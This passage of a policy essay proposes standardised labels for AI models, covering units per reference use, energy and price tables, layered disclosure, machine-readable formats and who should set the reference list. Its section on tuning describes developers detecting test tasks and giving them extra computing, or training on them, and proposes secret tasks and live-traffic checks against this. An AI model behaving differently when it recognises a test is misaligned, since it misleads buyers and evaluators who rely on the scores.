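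The first table lets a buyer compare two models on the same work. It also shows the energy used per solved task. Running 1,000 one-day tasks uses 960 kWh and 400 of them succeed, so the average is 2.4 kWh per solved task.

The second table, like the European 100-gram column, is for people whose work matches none of the reference uses. Suppose a lawyer gives the model a contract of 100,000 tokens and gets back a memo of 5,000. Reading takes 0.04 kWh and writing 0.01, so the job uses 0.05 kWh and costs $0.25. The price is exactly proportional to the tokens because the developer charges by the token, but the electricity use is only roughly proportional. For simplicity, the specimen's electricity figures for the four uses are calculated from these rates, but a real label would need separate measurements.

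### How each line gets its unit

A standards body, not the developer, should assign the unit for each line. It could do so by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

| Question about the line | Unit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Could a single case be catastrophic, or does the risk come from people who seek it out? | None; a warning states what testers achieved and under what conditions | Help with weapons |
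| Is it a total for the model, whatever the amount of use? | Stated once | Training energy, number of parameters |
| Does it depend on how much the model may spend, without adding up across tasks? | Share of a reference use solved at each budget | Capability |
| Does it grow roughly in step with the tokens of each kind? | Per million tokens and per 1,000 reference uses | Electricity, price |
| Does it add up across similar uses, but not across tokens? | Per 1,000 reference uses | False statements, wrong reports of success |

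Asking about catastrophic harm first keeps it out of the averages. Otherwise, the label could count dangerous biological advice as an ordinary error per 1,000 uses, and the rate would round to almost zero.

Some lines on the label, such as training energy, shouldn't have a denominator. To report training energy per use, a developer would have to guess how often people will use the model before it is retired, and a higher guess would give a smaller figure. *Position* would require at least the energy of the final training run. If a developer trained the model on a larger model's outputs, the label would also link to the larger model's training energy, which seems better than inventing a share for each query.

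Some lines on the label, such as waiting time, will still need judgement. Waiting times can't be added together, because a user can run ten agents at once, and they don't depend on the budget in any simple way. Reporting the median and a slow case for each reference use would probably be enough.

### A limit on the reader's attention

Unlike a food packet, a web page has no fixed area, so the limit on an AI label has to be based on readers' attention.

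People who use AI heavily already have little attention to spare. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People that busy are unlikely to study long documentation for each new model.

The specimen has 13 lines but about 30 figures, roughly twice as many as a standard US nutrition panel. That is probably close to the limit for a first page, and may already be too much. A sensible rule would cap the number of lines, so that each new one has to replace an old one. *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety* (Gilbert, Adler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on health AI, calls for user testing. Such testing could show whether people find the right number and draw the right conclusion from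 it.

Gilbert and colleagues also want labels to link to deeper layers of information. The specimen's second layer would hold the evaluation settings, confidence intervals, results by subject and the share of runs that reached the spending limit. The third would hold transcripts and old test tasks. The standard has to specify which layer each item belongs to, so that a developer can't put a good score on the first page and move a bad one to the third layer.

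According to *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Crisan and colleagues built interactive model cards that readers could explore, and collected feedback from analysts without AI expertise.

Layers won't satisfy every reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that some care about the model, some about the whole system and some about the company. Benchmark results may help a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor, who might want to know which board member is responsible for risk. That information belongs in a company report, and adding it would make the label worse for buyers.

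### A version for software

*Position* proposes a format such as JSON for its machine-readable label so that people can read it too. It cites one precedent, the software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a program's components. A US executive order and later purchasing rules made these lists a practical requirement for suppliers, without a treaty or worldwide law.

A machine-readable label could do something that no printed label can, which is to adapt the serving to the reader. Suppose a company's logs show 5,000 questions, 200 documents and 10 one-day tasks each day. Software could combine them with the specimen's figures:

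| | Uses per day | Electricity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5,000 | 4.4 kWh | $22 |
| Documents | 200 | 3.6 kWh | $18 |
| One-day tasks | 10 | 9.6 kWh | $48 |
| Total | 5,210 | 17.6 kWh | $88 |

The ten agent tasks make up 0.2% of the uses but 55% of both the electricity and the price. The company could run the same calculation for a rival model and see which is cheaper for its mix of uses.

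The calculation works only if every developer reports the same uses. The data format should therefore store the unit, the reference use, the budget and the model version in separate fields beside each value, so software can block comparisons between figures that don't match.

### Tuning to the reference uses

The most serious objection is that developers would optimise for the label, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests. In 2015 US regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to apply their full pollution controls only when they recognised a test. The European Union has since added tests on public roads to its laboratory tests.

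An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by detecting the reference tasks and giving them extra computing. It could also train on the tasks, which would raise the score without making the model more useful. Or it could improve the model at reading long documents in general, because the label measures that. A label should encourage this last kind of tuning, which is why the tasks need to resemble real work.

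Three precautions would make the other kinds harder. The standards body can publish a description of each reference use but keep the tasks secret and replace some of them every year. Testers can buy access through ordinary accounts, which makes them harder to recognise. Developers can also be required to report the average electricity use and price for similar jobs in live traffic, as a counterpart to the road test. If the label lists 18 kWh per 1,000 documents and live traffic of similar length averages 30 kWh, the difference should be investigated.

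Secret tasks cost much more to make than to run. Having three experts time each of the 100 one-day tasks would take 2,400 hours of expert work. At the specimen's prices, one attempt at every task in all four sets would cost about $680, and six attempts about $4,100, not counting scoring. Since every developer can share the same tasks, it makes sense for a public body to pay to make them once.

### New uses and new versions

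The reference uses would also need frequent updates, because the way people use AI changes quickly. In seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to over 70% in a year.

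A serving defined in tokens would go out of date within months. The average input per request on OpenRouter quadrupled between early 2024 and November 2025, so it grew by 25%, the FDA's threshold for a revision, about every three and a half months. Reference uses defined by the task avoid most of these revisions, because reading a 30,000-word document is the same task however many tokens a model uses.

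The list would still need a yearly review. Images are an obvious candidate for a fifth column if their share keeps growing. Testers should also drop a column once nearly every model solves all the tasks in it for a trivial price. To keep old and new labels comparable, they could run both lists for a year before dropping the old one.

A developer can change a model without changing its name, so the label should apply to one exact version and expire when the developer changes the model's weights, default reasoning effort, standing instructions or safeguards. To avoid a full retest after every small update, the developer could rerun the questions and documents, which cost under $100 at the specimen's prices, and repeat the agent tests only if a result changed by more than a set tolerance. This would miss an update that affected only agents, so any change to the agent software should trigger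 the full set of tests.

### Who could set the list

Developers have the best usage data, but they shouldn't choose the reference uses, because a company whose model is good at short questions would have an incentive to argue that short questions are typical. The published surveys define their units differently, and each covers only some of the products. A regulator could ask all large developers for the same table once a year, counting tasks, tokens and users by type of job, and have an auditor check it. A panel of volunteers who share their logs from every service they use would provide an independent check and be more like a real food survey.

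In Europe, the Commission could set the list with its existing powers under the AI Act and leave the secret tasks to independent testers. In the United States, New York's new AI office might be able to do the same. Large buyers could act sooner by refusing to buy a model without the label, an approach that worked for software bills of materials.

The body that sets the list will face pressure from the largest companies. *Position* warns that established firms can capture technical standards and turn them into barriers, for instance by tying the standards to their own tools or making compliance too expensive for small competitors. Open test software and publicly funded tasks would reduce that risk. Giving small developers and buyers a vote on the yearly changes, and requiring the body to publish the usage data behind each change, would also help.
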